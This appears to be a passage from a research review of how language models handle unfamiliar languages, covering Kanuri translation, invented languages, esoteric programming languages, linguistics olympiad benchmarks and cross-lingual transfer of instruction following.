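Shaw and colleagues suspected that the Kalamang sentences were too easy. They prepared the same kinds of materials for Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers around Lake Chad but little text online. Native speakers translated new sentences of realistic length, such as one about using adapted communication with non-verbal patients.

GPT-4.1 scored much lower than it did in Kalamang. On sentences written around dictionary words, it scored 13.6 with no materials, 17.7 with a dictionary and the full 373-page grammar, and 19.2 with the dictionary and the 2,001 sentence pairs from that grammar. It reached 32.6 on simple sentences from a Kanuri handbook, so harder sentences explain some of the drop from Kalamang.

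A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translated 102 of the dictionary-based sentences from the same materials and scored 19.3. To compare meaning, Kanuri speakers translated every version back into English, and an English speaker chose between each one and a native speaker's translation without knowing which was which. Based on the published percentages, the model with sentence pairs won about 14 of the 102 comparisons, the linguist about 13, and the model with the full grammar about 10. These differences are too small to rank the methods, but the linguist also struggled to produce good Kanuri from a grammar. The grammar books may therefore be partly at fault, since linguists write them to describe languages rather than to teach them.

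The finding that models ignore grammatical explanations may not hold for today's reasoning models. Neither GPT-4.1 nor Gemini 1.5 Flash reasons at length before answering, which could matter a lot because applying a grammar rule means finding it, checking that it applies, and changing the word or the word order. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Marmonier and colleagues in which models showed some ability to learn invented languages from descriptions of their grammar. Training on written reasoning greatly improved this ability, though less so for complex features. The 2026 paper uses reinforcement learning to train models to make better use of dictionaries, grammars and examples in the prompt.

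### Twenty-one invented languages

Invented languages can be used to compare languages that resemble existing ones with languages that don't. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) contains sentences in 21 invented languages, each with an English translation. The vocabulary of 16 is adapted from existing languages, while most words in the other five (Klingon, Quenya, Sindarin, Kotava and Láadan) were made up from scratch. "This country is small" is *Iste pais es parve* in Interlingua, which anyone who knows Spanish or Latin can more or less read. "A woman is reading" is *laDtaH be'* in Klingon.

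The researchers tested 12 models with no materials in the prompt and extended reasoning switched off. The ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, averaged 35.2 on chrF++ when translating into English from languages with adapted vocabulary, and 14.5 from those built from scratch. When translating from English, they averaged 21.3 and 9.2 respectively.

The scoring accounts for part of these gaps. A model that copied the Interlingua sentence would get some points, because Interlingua and English share many strings of letters. Jeong and colleagues therefore also subtracted the score that copying would get.

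| Models | Direction | Adapted vocabulary | Built from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight models | Into English | 20.1 | 4.5 |
| Ten open-weight models | From English | 5.9 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | Into English | 33.8 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | From English | 22.6 | 15.6 |

When translating into the languages built from scratch, the open-weight models did slightly worse than they would have by copying the English. Asked for "A woman is reading" in Klingon, one wrote only *nuqneH*, a well-known greeting. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the correct sentence. When these two models translate into English, the gap nearly disappears, probably because they learned a good deal of Klingon and Quenya in pretraining. Resemblance to known languages seems to matter most for models that have learned little of the language itself.

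The researchers used OLMo 2, whose pretraining text is searchable, to estimate how much of each language a model had seen. They took up to 10,000 eight-token sequences from each language's sentences and counted how often each occurred in that text. The average count correlated with translation scores for languages with adapted vocabulary, at 0.734 and 0.558 in the two directions. They found no such correlation for languages built from scratch, but there were only five of these and the model could hardly translate most of them, so the scores varied little.

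Some of the languages with adapted vocabulary were also hard for the models. The models scored much lower on Volapük, published in the 19th century, than on similar languages such as Ido. Volapük takes many words from English and German but alters them so heavily that few are recognizable. A borrowed word helps a model only if enough of its original form survives.

### Adding a word list, and training on sentences

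If resemblance to a familiar language helps by supplying vocabulary, a word list should help most with languages that lack that resemblance. Jeong and colleagues tested this by adding to the prompt the dictionary entry closest in spelling to each word in the sentence. When translating into English, Qwen3.5-9B gained an average of 9.8 points for languages built from scratch and 5.1 for the others, while OLMo 2 13B gained 8.2 and 6.2. The models could evidently use word meanings given in the prompt.

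The researchers also trained models on sentence pairs in eight of the languages. This training changes the weights, so it isn't in-context learning. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's average scores when translating into English.

| Training tokens | Six languages with adapted vocabulary | Quenya and Klingon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7 | 14.6 |
| 16,384 | 49.2 | 17.9 |
| 131,072 | 53.6 | 38.8 |
| 1,048,576 | 58.6 | 64.8 |

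The model's scores on Quenya and Klingon barely improved at first and then rose steeply. Kotava, which has less training text, showed a similar pattern. On languages with vocabulary adapted from known languages, the model started far ahead and improved gradually. Resemblance to known languages therefore gives a head start, but enough training can make up for the lack of one. The final scores don't show that Quenya is easier than Esperanto, because the test sentences came from the same collections as the training sentences, and some collections may be more repetitive than others.

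Most of the languages were harder to write than to read, but Toki Pona was easier to write. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 52.1 when writing it and 34.5 when translating it into English. Toki Pona has only about 130 words, so its users combine them to describe everything else. A hovercraft can be a "water-moving house" and an eel a "rope fish". Jeong and colleagues explain that a reader has to work out which of many possible meanings the writer intended. The scoring may also add to the difference in scores, since two texts drawn from 130 words will share many words by chance.

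### Rare programming languages

The evidence from programming languages at first looked much less favourable to in-context learning. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five leading models 80 short problems in each of five deliberately awkward languages. These include Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Whitespace, whose programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. GitHub labels 684,596 public projects as Python, but only 2,028 as Brainfuck and 125 as Whitespace. The best models solved every problem in Python but no more than 11.2% in any of the five languages.

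In Sharma and Chopra's *EsoLang-Bench*, every prompt included the language's full documentation, and adding three solved examples made no significant difference (*p* = 0.505). The paper reports an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, but its table of scores implies a gain of 0.25, with 26 of 2,000 attempts succeeding without examples and 31 with them. Its abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference concludes that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model learned in training and don't enable genuine learning.

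An earlier study cited by Sharma and Chopra supports the view that resemblance matters. In Pyth, a language derived from Python, examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. But three examples may have been too few to show whether models can learn a language like Brainfuck. The models solved only problems from the easiest of four levels, so an improvement in understanding might not have produced many more complete programs. The models' errors also differed between languages. GPT-5.4's Brainfuck programs usually ran but often did the wrong thing, while most of its Whitespace programs weren't valid code.

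Later results weaken the conference abstract's conclusion. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) gave models the same problems in four of the languages, but let them edit files, run their programs without limit and submit up to three answers. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Weaker models still did badly. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, solved 24.7%.

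The strongest models often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing it directly, which let them name memory cells and reuse working parts. In one case, Opus 4.6 directly wrote a Brainfuck program of 1,884 bytes, which failed, and then a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of correct Brainfuck. When the researchers banned this method, Opus 4.6's score in Brainfuck fell from 64 of 80 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4's from 79 to 29. GPT-5.4 had solved only two problems from the documentation alone, so running and correcting programs still helped a great deal.

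Sharma and colleagues also tried to teach the method to weaker models. Given a written description of it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems. When they added Python code for building Brainfuck programs, but no solved problems, it solved 64. As with the Kalamang grammar, material the model could reuse directly helped much more than an explanation.

These results show that a score without tools can greatly underestimate what a model can do with an unfamiliar language. The models had surely seen some Brainfuck before, so the results don't measure how much they learned during the task.

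### Learning or resemblance

A model can translate Interlingua into English without having learned any Interlingua, by treating it as odd Spanish or Latin. When Jeong and colleagues asked for "This country is small" in Interlingua, one small model wrote *Haec patria est parva*, which is Latin. Such a model falls back on the most similar language it was trained on. A model that learns from the prompt should also be able to translate a language unlike any in its training data.

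To tell whether a model learns from the prompt or relies on resemblance to languages it already knows, researchers would need to change how familiar a language looks while keeping the information in the prompt the same. They could invent a grammar and give it two vocabularies, one adapted from Spanish and one random, with a complete word list for each. They could then keep the words and replace a common word order with a rare one that is just as simple to state. A model that learns from the prompt should gain about as much from it in every version, while one that relies on resemblance should do worse as the language becomes less familiar. The random words would have to take about as many tokens as the Spanish-based ones; otherwise the tokenizer could cause the difference in performance.

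The choice of test sentences matters too. In a language that puts the object first and the subject last, "the dog saw the child" is written in the order "the child saw the dog". A model that ignores this rule will reverse the meaning, but its translation would still score high on chrF++. A better measure would be how often the model correctly identifies who saw whom. Linguistics olympiad problems, in which solvers work out a language's rules from a few examples, also depend on such details.

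In *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, Taguchi and Sproat (2025) had models rearrange and label English sentences to fit nine invented grammars, including one with an extremely rare combination of features. Models handled common patterns notably better than rare ones, even though putting the verb last, as Turkish does, is no harder in principle than putting the object first and the subject last, as very few languages do. The best models did much better than the weakest. Models also struggled when a single prompt contained the whole grammar, so the researchers had them apply one feature at a time.

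Models can therefore follow a stated rule, but they do so more reliably when it resembles rules in their training data. The evidence that they learn from the prompt is stronger for vocabulary than for grammar. Word lists helped most in the languages with the least familiar vocabulary, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models relied only on resemblance to their training data. Models also benefited from consistent word substitutions in the cipher experiments. But applying an unfamiliar grammar rule usually takes several steps, compared with one for looking up a word.

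## Linguistics olympiad problems as a test of reasoning

A linguistics olympiad problem gives only a few translated words or sentences, and the solver has to work out the language's rules from them without a grammar book. Secondary school students solve these problems in competitions, so researchers can compare models with people who are also seeing the language for the first time.

### A self-sufficient problem

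*The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) describes self-sufficiency as a core principle of linguistics olympiad problems, meaning that a solver needs no knowledge of foreign languages or advanced linguistics. Here is a small example in an invented language.

| Word | Meaning |
|---|---|
| tane-ka | I eat |
| tane-su | you eat |
| mo-tane-ka | I ate |
| mo-piru-su | you slept |

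The task is to say "I sleep". The first two words differ only in their endings, and their meanings differ only in who is eating, so *-ka* means "I", *-su* means "you" and *tane* means "eat". The third word is the first with *mo-* added, and its meaning is the same but in the past, so *mo-* marks the past tense. Removing *mo-* and *-su* from the fourth word leaves *piru*, "sleep". The present tense has no prefix, so "I sleep" is *piru-ka*.

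The last step assumes that "sleep" follows the same pattern as "eat". A linguist studying a real language would have to check this, since many languages have irregular verbs. An olympiad solver can rely on it, because a fair problem includes evidence of any irregularity that affects the answers.

Real problems usually have no hyphens, so the solver must also discover that *motaneka* has three parts. This example is a "Rosetta Stone" problem, in which each example comes with its translation. In a "chaos-and-order" problem, the translations are in random order and the solver has to match them to the examples. At the International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL), each contestant has six hours to solve five problems, and teams of four work together on a sixth.

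### Three collections of problems

Bean and colleagues built *LINGOLY* (2024) from UK Linguistics Olympiad problems, with 1,133 questions at five levels of difficulty. To detect answers that come from memory, they also asked the questions without the examples. Nobody could work out "I sleep" without the four words above, so a model that still answered *piru-ka* would probably have seen the language or the problem before. According to *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025), models outperformed people on several types of problem in this collection but still had difficulty with multi-step reasoning when memory couldn't help.

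*Linguini* (Sánchez, Alastruey et al., 2024) instead uses problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL). It has 894 questions from 160 problems in 75 languages, most of which have very little text online. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, answered 24.05% of the questions exactly right, and the best open model, Llama 3 70B, answered 8.84%. Without the examples given in the problems, Claude 3 Opus scored only 1.23%, so nearly all its correct answers depended on them.

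The researchers also took 16 problems that Claude 3 Opus had solved well and rewrote them in four other alphabets. Its average score fell from 85.7% in Latin letters to 65.3% in Greek, 63.3% in Georgian, 56.1% in Cyrillic and 38.8% in Armenian. On 13 of the 16 problems, it did at least as well in one of the new alphabets as in Latin letters, which the researchers take as evidence that it relied on the examples. But this comparison uses the best of the four new scores for each problem. The averages are also hard to interpret, because the researchers picked problems on which the model had done well, so its scores would probably have fallen somewhat on any second attempt.

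One of the 16 results suggests that the model used its knowledge of Georgian. On a problem about the language, it scored 80% in Latin letters, 100% in the Georgian alphabet and no more than 13.3% in the other three scripts.

In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) made this kind of test more systematic. They took 82 UK problems, removed the languages' names and respelled each language in up to six ways, turning 1,005 questions into 6,995. They aimed to make a model's knowledge of the language useless while keeping every step of the solution.

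Swapping letters at random would have made some problems unsolvable. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i* and *-suz* after *o* or *u*. The vowels in each pair sound similar, which helps a solver see the rule. Khouja and colleagues therefore swapped whole pairs of vowels. The respelling below is an invented example that swaps *e* with *o* and *i* with *u*, and also changes the consonants.

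| Meaning | Turkish | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| house | ev | od |
| without a house | evsiz | odmup |
| salt | tuz | kip |
| without salt | tuzsuz | kipmip |

The ending is now *-mup* after *o* or *u* and *-mip* after *e* or *i*, so the solver can find the rule the same way. If the respelling had swapped *e* with *o* but left *i* and *u* alone, the rule would have grouped *o* with *i* and *e* with *u*, pairs that have little in common in pronunciation.

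The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, but the top score on the respelled ones was 48%, by GPT-5. It solved 81% of the respelled questions at the easiest level and 31% at the hardest. Reasoning before answering raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 30% to 44%.

Two further results suggest that knowledge of the languages had inflated the original scores. Without the examples, GPT-4o answered 8% of the original questions correctly but only 2% of the respelled ones. In one case, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh. Respelling also lowered scores by a similar amount when the researchers tested some models on five problems from 2025 that were not yet online. The models couldn't have memorized the answers to those problems, but they could still have known something about the languages.

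### What else respelling changes

Unfamiliar spelling might make a problem harder for any solver, so lost knowledge may not explain the whole drop from 59% to 48%. Khouja and colleagues tested this on 172 people, who each received either the original or the respelled version of one of six fairly easy problems. Respelling lowered their performance by 5.7%. On the same problems, performance fell by 8.6% for the average model but by only 5.8% for reasoning models. The effect of knowledge may therefore be small for reasoning models on easy problems.

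Respelling also changes how a tokenizer splits the words. To test the effect, the researchers gave the multilingual model Aya-23-35B the problems both with normal tokens and with every character as a separate token. Using single-character tokens lowered its score from 8.7% to 5.3% on the original problems and from 5.0% to 3.5% on the respelled ones. The researchers conclude that the standard tokenizer was not the main obstacle. But Aya solved so few problems that the test had little chance of detecting an improvement. A better test would use a model that solves many olympiad problems and also handles single-character tokens well, as Qwen3-32B did on arithmetic.

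The pattern across languages doesn't settle the matter either. Respelling lowered scores by 59 percentage points on a Japanese problem and a Finnish one, and by 57 on an Italian one. On harder problems, the drop tended to be larger for languages with more speakers. We would expect this if models know more about those languages. But tokenizers also have more suitable tokens for them, so respelling disrupts the tokens more than in a language whose words were already split into fragments.

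Khouja and colleagues also scored each question by the model's worst result on any version of it. GPT-5's score fell to 29% by this measure, which they take as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. But taking the worst of several attempts lowers any score that varies by chance. Without a comparison to repeated attempts at the same version, the lower score doesn't show how much the spelling contributed.

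### Finding the parts of a word

In *UNVEILING* (2025), Choudhary and colleagues studied what makes 629 problems difficult for models. Models tended to score lower on problems that involved more morphology, the way a language builds words from smaller parts. The correlation reached about −0.44 in some tests, so even there morphology explained less than a fifth of the variation in scores.

In an example from Ulwa, *kahma* means "iguana", and *-mana-*, which marks "your" when speaking to several people, goes inside the word, so "your iguana" is *kahmanama*. Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana*, which has the possessive in the wrong form and place. Khouja and colleagues give this as a reason to score answers by exact match, since scoring by similarity of spelling would give the wrong answer most of the points.

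*UNVEILING* found that models solve more problems when the boundaries between the parts of words are marked, a result that *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) also discusses. There are at least two possible reasons. Marks such as the hyphens in *mo-tane-ka* spare the solver from having to find the boundaries. They may also make the tokens match the parts. Without hyphens, a tokenizer might split *taneka* into "tan" and "eka" but *motaneka* into "mot", "ane" and "ka", so the two words would have no token in common.

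By contrast, when Khouja and colleagues put a dash between all the characters, Aya's score on the original problems fell from 8.7% to 5.1%. This is weak evidence because Aya did poorly overall, but it suggests that where the boundaries fall matters more than having smaller tokens.

### From 8 of 98 items to a gold-level score

In 2025, a leading model still did badly on new IOL problems. *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?* (yongzx, 2025), by a PhD student, tested GPT-5 Pro on two parts of that year's team problem, about the Camling language of Nepal. The model had to match words with their meanings. Without web access, it got 8 of 98 items right. With web access it did far better, but it found material about the language and, for one part, reported checking its answers against the official solutions.

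The test was informal and presented the problems as screenshots. GPT-5 Pro had solved three of six International Mathematical Olympiad problems in the same format, which yongzx took as evidence that screenshots were suitable. But Camling may be harder to read from an image, because a model can't use context to correct a misread letter in a word it has never seen.

A year later, the IOL-AI Challenge tested models on the five individual problems of IOL 2026 before they were published. The problems covered sounds and spelling in Central Alaskan Yup'ik, colour terms in Yélî Dnye, sentence structure in Iquito, kinship in Sakurabiat and verbs in Komnzo. Members of the official jury graded five sets of solutions by the same criteria they used for students, without knowing which system had written each set.

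| System | Jury score out of 100 | Equivalent result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | Gold medal (70.0 or more) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 | Silver medal (58.4 or more) |
| Best answers of four mid-size open models | 20.3 | Below honourable mention (35.3) |
| Winner of the open competition | 5.9 | Bottom 5% |
| Competition entry ranked 11th | 2.5 | Bottom 5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 would have come fourth among the 255 contestants. This result, published in August 2026, contrasts with earlier findings that even the strongest models did poorly on linguistics olympiad problems.

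The rise from 8 correct items to a gold-level score doesn't measure a year's progress, because the models, languages and tasks were different and the 2025 problem was meant for teams of four. In the 2026 test, models received the problems as text, and the jury also gave them credit for their explanations. The 2026 score is better evidence of ability because the medal thresholds come from students who solved the same problems.

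### How the jury awards points

Each of the five problems is worth 20 points. Before the contest, jurors draw up a scheme that gives points for correct answers and separate points for each main rule in the explanation. In the invented problem above, a solver who wrote only *piru-ka* might get some points for the answer but would lose those for stating that *mo-* marks the past and *-ka* means "I".

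At least two jurors independently graded each model's solution to each problem, then resolved any disagreements. They graded remotely in the week after the contest, so the grading conditions weren't quite the same as for the students.

Sánchez and colleagues also scored the answers automatically, using the geometric mean of the exact-match score and chrF, the measure of overlapping text used in the Kalamang test. Claude Opus 4.8 got 68.1% of answers exactly right and scored 82.9 on chrF, for a combined score of 75.1. The automatic scores ranked the five systems in the same order as the jury did. But the jury scored the two strongest systems about 4 points higher than the automatic method did, and the three weaker ones 12 to 14 points lower, partly because the automatic score didn't count their poor explanations and gave credit for partly correct words.

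### The gap to open models

The jury didn't grade any of the largest open models, so comparisons with them depend on the automatic scores.

| Model | Type | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proprietary | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Proprietary | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proprietary | 52.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Large open | 45.2 |
| GLM 5.2 | Large open | 45.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Mid-size open | 39.8 |

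The gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and the other proprietary models is larger than the gap between those models and the best open ones. The jury's results make mid-size open models look worse than they are. For each task, the researchers compared four models' answers with the official solutions and chose the best one for the jury to grade. Even with this selection, the combined answers had an automatic score of 33.5, lower than Qwen 3.8 27B scored on its own.

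Some of Claude Opus 4.8's lead depends on how the researchers processed the answers. It scored 61.0 before they used a program to remove item labels and other formatting, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.2 both before and after. In a separate experiment with three runs and without this processing, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 60.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 55.8. Claude Opus 4.8's score was therefore stable across runs, but its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol may be smaller than the table suggests.

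The order also changes on the older Linguini problems, where GPT-5.6 Sol got 33.8% exactly right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 26.9%. These scores may not be directly comparable with the 24.05% that Claude 3 Opus scored in 2024, because the two tests seem to count different things. The 2024 score is a share of 894 questions. The 2026 scores all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 160, so a model probably had to get every answer in a problem right to receive any credit.

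Scores also depend on how developers run a model. In the open competition, each entry had to finish within 30 minutes on one modest graphics processor. The winning team scored 19.8 under automatic grading, while the organizers had scored 9.4 with the same 14-billion-parameter model. Like other leading teams, the winners turned off a setting that discourages repeated characters, because words in these languages often repeat them. Having the model write out its reasoning lowered scores by about 1.6 points on average, probably because it used up time and made the final answers harder to extract.

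### Contradictory and invented rules

The jurors found that students usually gave one compact analysis of a whole problem, while models tended to explain each task separately. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave contradictory explanations of Yélî Dnye. In the earlier tasks, it wrote that the language forms nouns for objects by doubling colour terms. In a later task on how the colour terms arise, it correctly explained that some come from doubling and others from comparison.

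The prompts may partly explain this, because the researchers asked for a separate explanation for each task, whereas a student writes one for the whole problem. Gemini could find the right rule but didn't use it consistently across its separate explanations. It might not have contradicted itself in a single long answer.

Models also invented rules to make a mistaken analysis fit the data. In Komnzo, Gemini divided two verb forms in the wrong places and then proposed a sound change to explain why the pieces didn't match. Weaker systems invented data as well, such as a Yélî Dnye term for "completely black" and sounds that didn't appear in the Yup'ik problem. The competition winner wrote that a Komnzo word had a "th" suffix marking the subject, but the example given, *thafa*, begins with "th".

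Even the strongest models missed some general patterns. None identified the Komnzo element *-a-*, which appears in sentences about the less recent past. Models sometimes received no points for giving an example of a past and a future verb without naming the endings that distinguished them. The parts of the problems that students found hard tended to be hard for models too (correlation 0.57).

These faults are in the models' written explanations, which may not reflect how they reached their answers. A model can produce the right word and then justify it with a rule it didn't use. The jury's points for explanations therefore measure whether a model can state the rules, and only indirectly whether it used them.

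### Prior knowledge in the 2026 test

A model can't have memorized the solutions to unpublished problems, but it may still know something about the languages. Sánchez and colleagues found less than a megabyte each of web text labelled as Yup'ik and Yélî Dnye, and short English Wikipedia articles on all five languages.

They then gave nine models four-option multiple-choice questions. The models correctly answered 73% to 94% of the questions about the languages, such as where people speak them, but 38% to 75% of those that involved picking out a real word. Some of the word questions were easy to guess because the wrong options included scrambled words. For example, the options for a Yup'ik word were *at'aiqnt*, *aknaepvn*, *oykey* and *nanevpak*, and the correct answer, *nanevpak*, looks the most like an ordinary word.

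Models that scored higher on questions about the languages tended to solve more of the olympiad problems, but the correlation was only 0.38. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on the problems than Kimi K2.6 despite averaging 68.7% on the knowledge questions to Kimi's 83.2%, so knowledge of the languages doesn't explain Claude's lead.

The researchers also removed the languages' names and background information from the problems. This changed the scores of seven models by between −11.7 and +7.4 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The clearest effect was in Yélî Dnye, where the average score fell by 5.8 points. This drop may have nothing to do with prior knowledge, because *dnye* means "language", so seeing the name helps a solver translate *nkéli dnye* as "English language".

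Sánchez and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge doesn't significantly help models solve these problems. The evidence is consistent with this but doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. For Claude Opus 4.8, for example, the uncertainty range runs from a loss of 15.2 points to a gain of 10. A model might also recognize a language from its words even when the name is removed. Respelling the 2026 problems using Khouja and colleagues' method would be a more direct test.

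Knowledge of languages in general is harder to remove. A model has probably read descriptions of hundreds of languages, so it may expect vowel patterns like those of Turkish or doubled words that express a related meaning. Several models' written reasoning on the Sakurabiat problem referred to kinship in the wider Tupian family. Such expectations can mislead. On the Yélî Dnye problem, models considered Austronesian patterns even though they were told in the problem that the language has no known relatives. Students who have practised on past problems have similar expectations, though from far fewer languages.

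### Answers that survive missing evidence

Another way to find out whether a model uses the examples is to remove one that it needs. In August 2026, Majmudar and Filatova introduced the Question Damage Score for this purpose and applied it to 53 UK problems. An example's score is the number of questions that depend on a word found in no other example:

```
damage(example) = number of questions whose text or answer
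                  contains a word that only this example has
```

In a problem about Pali, an ancient Indian language, the word *hoti* ("is") appears in only one example, *samano tathāgato hoti* ("The philosopher is enlightened"). Two questions need this word, so the example has a score of 2. In 46 of the 53 problems, at least one example has a score above zero.

The researchers removed the highest-scoring example from each problem and told three models to write "N/A" if they couldn't answer a question from the remaining information. These replies count as wrong in the table. The last column shows the results with all the examples removed.

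| Model | Complete problem | One key example removed | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 66.2% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5% | 40.6% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 29.3% | 15.1% |

The small drops in the middle column are expected, because most questions don't depend on the missing example. The last column shows that Gemini kept more than a third of its score without any examples, so knowledge, memory or guessing could account for a substantial part of its performance on these published problems.

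The models rarely flagged missing information. Claude did so most often, but removing a random example made it stop answering 10 problems, and removing a key example made it stop answering 11. Its refusals therefore had little to do with how much information was missing.

Majmudar and Filatova also asked Gemini to judge whether each altered problem was still solvable. In 21 of the 53 problems, Gemini scored at least as high on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the complete problem, and in seven of these it scored higher. On a Cherokee problem, for instance, its score rose from 70% to 90% without the key example.

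An unchanged score doesn't necessarily indicate memorization, because Gemini may have answered the affected question wrongly both times. On one of the 21 problems, about Saisiyat, it scored zero throughout. The improvements could also be chance, since the researchers ran each version only once.

The most informative cases are five problems where Gemini judged a version unsolvable but still answered every question on it correctly. The problems concern Estonian, Ilokano, Old English, Swedish and Welsh. Models have probably seen a lot of text in most of these languages, so Gemini may have supplied the missing words from memory. It may also have been wrong that the problems were unsolvable.

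The damage score treats each word as a single unit, so it can understate or exaggerate the damage. In the invented problem, *mo-piru-su* scores zero for the question about "I sleep" because that word doesn't appear in the question or its answer, even though it is the only source of *piru* and nobody could answer without it. If the answer to a question included *tane-ka*, removing that word from the examples would count as making the question unanswerable. But a solver could rebuild it from the other three words, which still show that *tane* means "eat" and *-ka* means "I".

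Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that their method can't tell whether a model relied on memory or inferred the answer in a way that the score misses. Counting the meaningful parts of words instead of whole words would remove much of this uncertainty. They didn't do this because their problems cover 52 languages, many of which lack reliable software for dividing words. But the official solutions to olympiad problems often explain how the words divide, so a linguist could mark the parts by hand. Using the improved score on unpublished, respelled problems would then leave little chance that a model succeeded by remembering the answers or the language.

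## Which trained behaviours carry over to unfamiliar languages and encodings

Olympiad problems test what a model can work out about a language, but not whether the behaviours that post-training taught it in English carry over to that language. These behaviours include following instructions, answering in the right language and declining harmful requests. A request in an unfamiliar form can have three outcomes, shown here for a Swahili request for three short tips on sleeping better.

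| Outcome | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| The model did not understand | Swahili sentences about something else |
| It understood and behaved as trained | Three short tips in Swahili |
| It understood and did not behave as trained | Three short tips in English, or a translation of the request |

A low score can come from the first outcome or the third. To tell them apart, researchers need separate evidence that the model could read the request, such as a correct translation of it. Even then the two can be hard to separate, because a model can understand the topic of a request but miss a detail that matters.

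### Following instructions

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, gave early evidence that instruction following carries over. OpenAI made it by post-training GPT-3, and only a tiny minority of the training examples involved languages other than English or program code, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). In one test, both models received a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story ideas in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

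GPT-3 could evidently process the French well enough to stay near the topic, but it lacked the tendency to follow instructions, which InstructGPT had learned mostly from English training data. The evidence is thin, though. OpenAI picked the prompts by hand, did not count successes, and noted that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) measured how well instruction tuning in one language carries over to others. They used Google's PaLM 2, which was pretrained on hundreds of languages, and translated 4,640 instructions and replies into 11 languages. They then trained 12 versions of the model, each on a single language, and tested every version in all 12. A larger model compared each reply with one from the version trained in the test language. A score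 of 50 means the two versions were equally good, and 0 means the version trained in another language lost every comparison.

Every version followed instructions to some extent in languages absent from its post-training. The version trained on English did best on average. The one trained on Hindi did worst, but it still scored over 30 in nine of the other 11 languages. Replacing about 40 of the English examples with examples in other languages improved results considerably, and also helped in languages absent from post-training. With four training languages, the average score in six languages left out of post-training reached almost 50.

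A score of 50 means the model did as well as one trained in the same language, so its Swahili replies could reach that score and still be much worse than its English ones. All 12 languages were among the 50 most common in PaLM 2's pretraining data, which may be why Shaham and colleagues found no significant link between transfer and a language's share of that data.

Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, included languages that the model barely knew. They trained Llama 2 7B, whose pretraining text was overwhelmingly English, on 3,200 conversations, at each step replacing 200 English ones with conversations in another language. For languages with at least 0.2 billion tokens in pretraining, such as German, Finnish and Bulgarian, helpfulness rose sharply when a second training language was added and levelled off at three. In Greek, Hindi and Icelandic,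 it stayed low throughout. The replies in these languages were in the right language and looked convincing at first, but most were nonsense. This is a clear case of the first outcome, and a program that checked only the language of the replies would have missed it.

The sharp rise in the other languages is partly due to the scoring. Kew and colleagues gave the lowest helpfulness score to any reply in the wrong language, regardless of its content. Some of the gain from a second language therefore came from a model that already gave useful answers in English switching to German.

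Models trained to follow instructions only in English can also follow them in other languages. Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, trained Llama 2 13B on 15,000 English instructions and had fluent speakers rate its replies from 0 to 2. The replies averaged 1.77 for helpfulness in English and 1.35 across French, Portuguese and Russian. With only 1,000 English examples, helpfulness fell to 1.60 in English and 0.94 in the other languages. Large weight adjustments at each training step made the model more likely to reply in English, and very small ones left it poor at following instructions in some languages.

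Chirkova and Nikoulina also added demands to the instructions, such as a format or style. The model met 62% of these demands in English and 65% in Russian. But when asked to format its answer as a web page, it did so in 57% of cases in English and 14% in Russian. When asked to capitalize the first letter of each word, it did so in only 7% of cases in either language. Any test of this kind needs an English baseline to distinguish failures of transfer from failures that also occur in English.

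Another advantage of these demands is that a simple program can check many of them. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025) provides 541 such instructions in each of 30 languages, and *IndicIFEval* (2026) covers 14 Indian languages. If a user asked for three paragraphs and got exactly three paragraphs of nonsense, that would suggest the model had read that part of the instruction but couldn't write the language. Translators have to adapt some instructions, since a demand for capital letters makes no sense in Hindi, whose script has none.

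*English is Not All You Need* (2026) trained Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B on up to nine languages and compared how well they performed in a language when it was included in post-training and when it was left out. Training on several other languages could match training on the language itself if that language had plenty of text, but often could not if it was a low-resource language unlike the others.

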